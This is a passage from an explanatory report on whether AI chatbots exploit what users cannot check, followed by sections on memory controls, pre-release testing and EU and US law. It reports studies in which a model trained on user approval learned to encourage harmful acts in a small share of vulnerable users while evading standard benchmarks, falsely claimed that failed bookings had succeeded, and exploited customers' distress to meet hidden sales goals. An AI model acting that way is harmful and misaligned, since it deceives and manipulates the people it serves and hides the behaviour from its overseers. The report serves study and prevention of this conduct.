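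Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this can happen in simulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from users played by language models. In conversations that resembled therapy, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging their drug use, violence or theft. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with the rest.

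The exploitable users were probably easy to recognise, because their background information implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the effect remained without any mention of gullibility. But the simulated users still reacted in the ways the researchers had specified, so the 2% figure does not estimate how many real people a model could exploit.

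In another of their simulations, the model tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user had no way to see the error. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

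Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language missed the selective behaviour. The model's scores on them were the same before and after training in which 2% of users were exploitable. A fixed-question test would also miss the behaviour if none of its invented users resembled the people the model had learned to exploit.

### What researchers have tested since

Real people's approval can depend on their education, which is one condition for this kind of learning. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, which medical advice people found acceptable varied with their education. Some saw little value in a consultation that ended without a prescription. The study didn't train a model on those preferences.

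Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether a hidden sales goal leads models to exploit what customers reveal. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended, then told the model to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

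Each revealing statement had an opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". Jiang and colleagues counted replies that used the customer's statement as a reason to take the promoted option. They then measured how much more the hidden goal raised that rate for the vulnerable customer than for the other one. Across nine open models, the results were:

| What the customer disclosed | Extra exploitation |
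|---|---|
| Too little money | +10.4 points |
| Distress | +6.7 points |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 points |
| Nobody to ask for advice | No clear effect |

Of all 15 models, 12 exploited distress or money worries, while GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

The negative figure for low knowledge offers limited reassurance, because a reply counted as exploitative only if it used the customer's ignorance as an argument, as in "since you're new to this, take our package". The measure would miss false claims that a novice wouldn't recognise as false. The customers were also invented, and the model's goal came from an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what a model learns from approval.

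### Imitation, approval or targeting

A model that gives worse answers to people who can't check them might do so for at least three reasons. It might imitate patterns in its training data, such as simple or careless questions followed by poor answers. It might have learned that certain users approve of certain answers. Or it might target people, giving false answers that serve some goal when it estimates that the user can't check them.

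There is some direct evidence that models imitate the user's writing. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models versions of the same writing requests in more and less fluent English. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses. Raising one aspect of a request's fluency by a point on a four-point scale improved the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Weaker requests may also have conveyed the user's wishes less clearly, so imitation may not explain the whole effect.

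Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest both biased training data and human raters who reward answers that match their own misconceptions as causes. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its answers. Their ratings can therefore teach it to please raters in general, but not to adapt its mistakes to each one. Feedback from users is different because the conversation contains clues about the person giving it.

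Personal information can also make answers worse without any of these causes. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), simulated learners had 10.5% lower factual accuracy on average when the model teaching them used their personal histories. This kind of interference might help explain why Llama 3-8B did worse on science questions when given any of the four biographies that differed only in education and country. It can't fully explain the result, because the biographies of real PhD students didn't lower the model's score.

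Researchers could separate the explanations by testing a model before and after training on approval, and by varying whether someone will check its answer. The same user with little education could ask about a heart rate of 20 and add either "My sister is a cardiologist and will read your answer" or "My sister is a baker and will read your answer".

| Explanation | Before and after approval training | When an expert will check the answer |
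|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The gap exists before the training | Little change, as long as the wording stays similar |
| Reward for approval | The gap appears or grows, and errors match what those users like | Little change, unless checking affected approval in training |
| Targeting | The gap could appear at either stage | False answers become rarer, especially those that serve the goal |

One result in the last column wouldn't be enough, because mentioning a cardiologist might prompt a more careful medical answer. Researchers would also need to steer the model's internal estimate of whether the user can check, without changing the text, and show that this makes false answers more or less common. The explanations can also overlap, since Williams and colleagues' model learned from approval which users to target.

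A model's written reasoning can't establish whether the model exploits what the user cannot check. The model Williams and colleagues trained usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents a deployed system deliberately targeting people because they can't check its answers, though it may have happened. Yousefi and colleagues found that commercial models gave users unequal answers, but the users were invented. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites OpenAI's disclosure that year about flattery as a risk of learning from user feedback, which is evidence about approval in general rather than targeting.

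The closest evidence from real users comes from eight long transcripts of six people who suffered severe psychological harm during conversations with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues had three models score what the user seemed to want at different points. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini, increasingly rated these users as wanting support and validation as the conversations went on. But the models scored the transcripts afterwards, and the study didn't compare these users with people who weren't harmed. The scores therefore can't show that the original chatbots identified these people as vulnerable, or that they would have answered anyone else differently.

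## Limiting how estimates of users are made and used

Developers can limit misuse through their choices about which estimates of users to make, store and show to those users, how to use them, and what to test before release. Each limit can also remove something useful. If a chatbot ignores every sign that a smart-ring owner wrongly trusts the ring's reading, it can't exploit that trust to sell a heart scan, but it may also fail to correct the mistake.

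### Whether to infer at all

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studied which inferences people mind. The researchers built the Reflective Layer, a program that extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and has a language model draw conclusions from them. For example, the model might conclude from a request for help with a sick-leave note that the user feels pressure to work while ill.

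Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the US judged a total of 215 conclusions about themselves. Each person chose about six that stood out, and a program added six more that it had scored as especially sensitive. People were generally more interested than upset. They rated 77% of the conclusions as accurate and gave an average comfort score of 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

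Intrusive conclusions bothered people much more when they were also unexpected:

| How the person rated the conclusion | Conclusions | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratings for both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The 77% figure may be too high, because people readily accept vague descriptions of their own personality. The study also had few participants, who were familiar with AI, and the program's inferences may differ from those ChatGPT would make.

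Participants often objected when the program treated material from a task as a fact about them. One had pasted in a job description, and the program assumed that a detail in it described the participant. Another had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the program recorded an interest in acting. A system could avoid such errors by drawing conclusions only from what people say about themselves, but it would lose good evidence, such as a student's draft essay, which is a better guide to their writing than their own description of it.

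As the research with probes showed, developers also can't easily stop a model from inferring things such as a user's education. They can avoid recording the estimate and tell the model to ignore it, but they would still need to test whether the model's answers depend on it.

Another approach is to remove clues before the message reaches the chatbot. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, trained models to rewrite people's questions to reveal less about them. Over 94% of the rewritten questions no longer linked the user to the sensitive information, and their meaning stayed close to the original. But a rewritten question may still get a worse answer. If someone asks whether a heart rate of 45 is normal on beta blockers, which slow the heart, the answer depends on the mention of the drug.

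### What to store, and for how long

Storing an estimate lets a mistake in one conversation affect later ones. Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved, using chat histories donated by 80 people. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something, though the study searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and may have missed requests phrased differently. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure, and 35% of the participants had health information saved.

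A system can reduce this risk by storing what the user said separately from what the system concluded, as *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends. The record "asked what a lymphoma is" remains correct even if the conclusion "knows little about medicine" turns out to be wrong. The paper also recommends letting users limit information to one session or choose when it is deleted.

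Expiry dates are particularly useful for estimates of knowledge, because people forget. Suppose a tutor estimates a 95% probability that a student knows a skill, and the student has a 2% chance of losing it each week without practice. After a year without practice, the probability is 0.95 × 0.98⁵², or about 33%. A tutor that still relied on the old estimate would skip a lesson the student probably needs. If the estimate were deleted, the student would have to answer a few diagnostic questions.

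When a system doesn't store other information, users have to repeat it. By default, Anthropic's chatbot Claude doesn't store information about topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow it to, for example so that Claude remembers a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude never stores some information, including criminal history and immigration status.

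### What the user can see and correct

Participants in the Reflective Layer study wanted to correct false conclusions, restrict the use of accurate but private ones, and let temporary ones expire. Monteiro and colleagues recommend that systems also let people accept or reject each new conclusion and see the messages it was based on. Seeing those messages helped participants work out whether the program had misread the context or made something up.

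The major assistants offer some of these controls. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026):

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A summary that may leave things out | A list of all remembered topics | Saved instructions and past chats |
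| Does deleting a chat remove what the assistant remembers from it? | Not always | No | Yes, unless a connected app also contains it |
| Health and other sensitive subjects | Memory may include what the user shares | Off by default | Gemini may use what the user shares when Memory is on |

Completely deleting what a chatbot has stored about a user can take several steps. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the chatbot less likely to bring up a subject, but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, along with any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original.

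These controls mostly cover stored information. A model can also estimate things about the user from the current message, as the 2024 dashboard showed, and deleting memories doesn't prevent that. Google says Gemini offers some US subscribers a "Try without personalization" button, which regenerates a reply without the user's stored information. This provides a partial check, since comparing the two replies can show what difference that information made.

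Letting users correct an estimate of what they know can make the estimate less accurate, because self-ratings may match test scores poorly, as in RecQuest. Users should still be able to correct facts such as their profession directly. But if a student tells an AI tutor "I do know fractions", the tutor should let them show it by answering a few questions.

Too many requests for approval would be tiresome. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, one participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while another emphasised being able to edit stored memories. A sensible compromise is for the system to ask only about sensitive or surprising conclusions and keep the rest in a list the user can edit.

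### Which purposes may use the estimate

People may accept an estimate for one purpose and object to it for another. In the Reflective Layer study, average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used a conclusion to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the study can't show which mattered more.

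Companies' advertising policies differ considerably:

- OpenAI began testing ads in the US in February 2026. On ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, past chats and memories can help select them, but users can turn this off. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers don't receive the chats, and ads don't affect the chatbot's answers.
- Meta planned to personalise ads on Instagram and Facebook using people's conversations with its chatbot from 16 December 2025, with no way to opt out, as Nusca (2025), in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, reported. Instagram changed its privacy policy that day to cover these conversations, according to Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.
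- Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, and promises to tell users if that changes.

The strongest limit on how a company uses estimates of what users know is to keep them out of the system it uses to sell things. This prevents the company from targeting customers based on what they don't know. Explanations needn't get worse, but offers become less relevant and the company may lose revenue. ChatGPT users on the Free plan can already avoid ads altogether by accepting fewer messages and features.

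### What to test before release

A developer should run the fixed-question test and check the answers for false statements, missing warnings and recommendations to buy something. Requiring identical answers for every user would stop the system from usefully adapting its answers to what each user knows.

Testers of an AI tutor that sells courses could keep a student's answers the same and change the stored mastery estimate from 0.40 to 0.97. If the tutor still recommends the same remedial course, the estimate isn't the reason for the recommendation. Testers should also run the tutor with and without its sales instructions to see whether those instructions change its advice.

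Tests can easily miss targeting that affects only a small share of users. If a model mistreats 2% of users, a test with 100 randomly chosen user profiles has a 13% chance of including none of those users (0.98¹⁰⁰). Testers therefore need to include many profiles of people who might be easy to exploit, such as anxious beginners. This takes time and can delay a useful feature, but it doesn't make the finished product less helpful.

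### European law on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

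Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" and distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Lack of knowledge isn't on the list, so exploiting an adult's ignorance of medicine doesn't by itself break this rule. Deceiving that adult could still break Article 5(1)(a).

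Both bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding, explain how it interprets the bans. Influence is likely to count as lawful persuasion if it is transparent, supports free and informed consent and complies with other laws, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that significant harm can be financial, and that its seriousness depends partly on how vulnerable the affected person is.

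An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, may protect people with little knowledge better than the AI Act does. It bans misleading sales practices without requiring significant harm. A court judges a practice from the viewpoint of an average member of a group if the practice is likely to affect only that group, the group is identifiable and especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", and the seller could foresee this. Credulity is closer to lack of knowledge than anything in the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities, though the two aren't the same.

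### European law on education and inferred data

The AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions as high-risk, even when the results are used only to steer a student's learning. A school's mastery-based tutor would normally fall into this group. Its provider will have to manage risks, state the system's accuracy in its instructions and allow for human oversight.

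Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The bans it added to Article 5 concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to estimates of what people know. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, interests or behaviour. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak*, a case about an accountancy exam, that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. A mastery estimate linked to a student is very likely personal data too.

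People can therefore ask to see such an estimate and have inaccurate data corrected. The court added in *Nowak* that exam candidates can't use this right to correct their wrong answers. A student could object that the tutor had recorded someone else's answers, but couldn't demand a higher score by correcting their own mistakes.

A company also needs a legal basis for profiling, such as consent, and can't freely reuse data for an incompatible purpose. Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory in the EU and UK, so users there can withdraw their consent. Anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

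The GDPR has stricter rules for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Guidelines from European data-protection authorities say that targeted advertising usually doesn't have such effects, but might if the advertiser uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities.

### US rules on student data and deception

The US has no single equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on where the data came from and how old the student is:

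- The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act covers schools that receive federal education funding. A school can share student records with a contractor without consent if the contractor does work for the school, under its control, and uses the records only for that work.
- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires parental consent before an online service for children collects personal information from those under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lets schools consent for parents when the company uses the data only for education.
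- California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act bars services designed for schools from targeting ads with information they obtained through students' use. It allows them to use the data for adaptive learning.

The FTC Act covers everyone else, including adults who buy tutoring directly. It bans deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. The Act also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

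### Using mastery estimates to sell courses

Suppose a tutoring company estimates a 40% probability that a student can add fractions and wants to sell the student a €300 course. Some versions of this plan are clearly barred:

- The company can't tell a student with an estimate of 97% that they are far behind and need the course. That is misleading in the EU and deceptive in the US.
- In the EU, it can't keep using the estimate for marketing after the student objects.
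- In the US, it can't take records that a school shared for tutoring and use them to sell its own courses without the required consent. California's ban on targeted ads would also apply to a service designed for its schools.

An honest offer is clearly allowed if it goes to an adult who signed up directly and freely agreed to this use of their results. The app could show the message "You got three of ten fraction questions right. This optional course covers fractions and costs €300", label it as an offer and let the user turn such offers off. Advertising the course to all customers without using estimates of what they know is simpler. California's law explicitly allows companies to market educational products to parents if they don't use the protected student data.

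It is less clear whether a company in the EU could use an adult student's results to make sales offers without consent. The GDPR recognises direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest, but the company would have to weigh that against the student's interests and reasonable expectations. Someone who answered questions to learn may not expect the answers to lead to a sales offer.

The law is also unclear on whether the company may choose customers because they know too little to judge the course. The AI Act doesn't list lack of knowledge as a vulnerability, but the company might break the Act if it exploited a child's age or a family's poverty. A regulator would still have to decide whether the likely harm was significant, which could depend on how much €300 matters to the family.

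The company could even increase sales without misstating a student's score. With the parameters from the BKT example, a student reaches a 95% mastery threshold after three right answers in a row but needs five to reach 99%. If the company offers the course to everyone below the threshold, raising the threshold would bring in more customers. Telling students they "haven't mastered" fractions could be misleading if the company chose the threshold to sell courses, though a stricter threshold might be good teaching.
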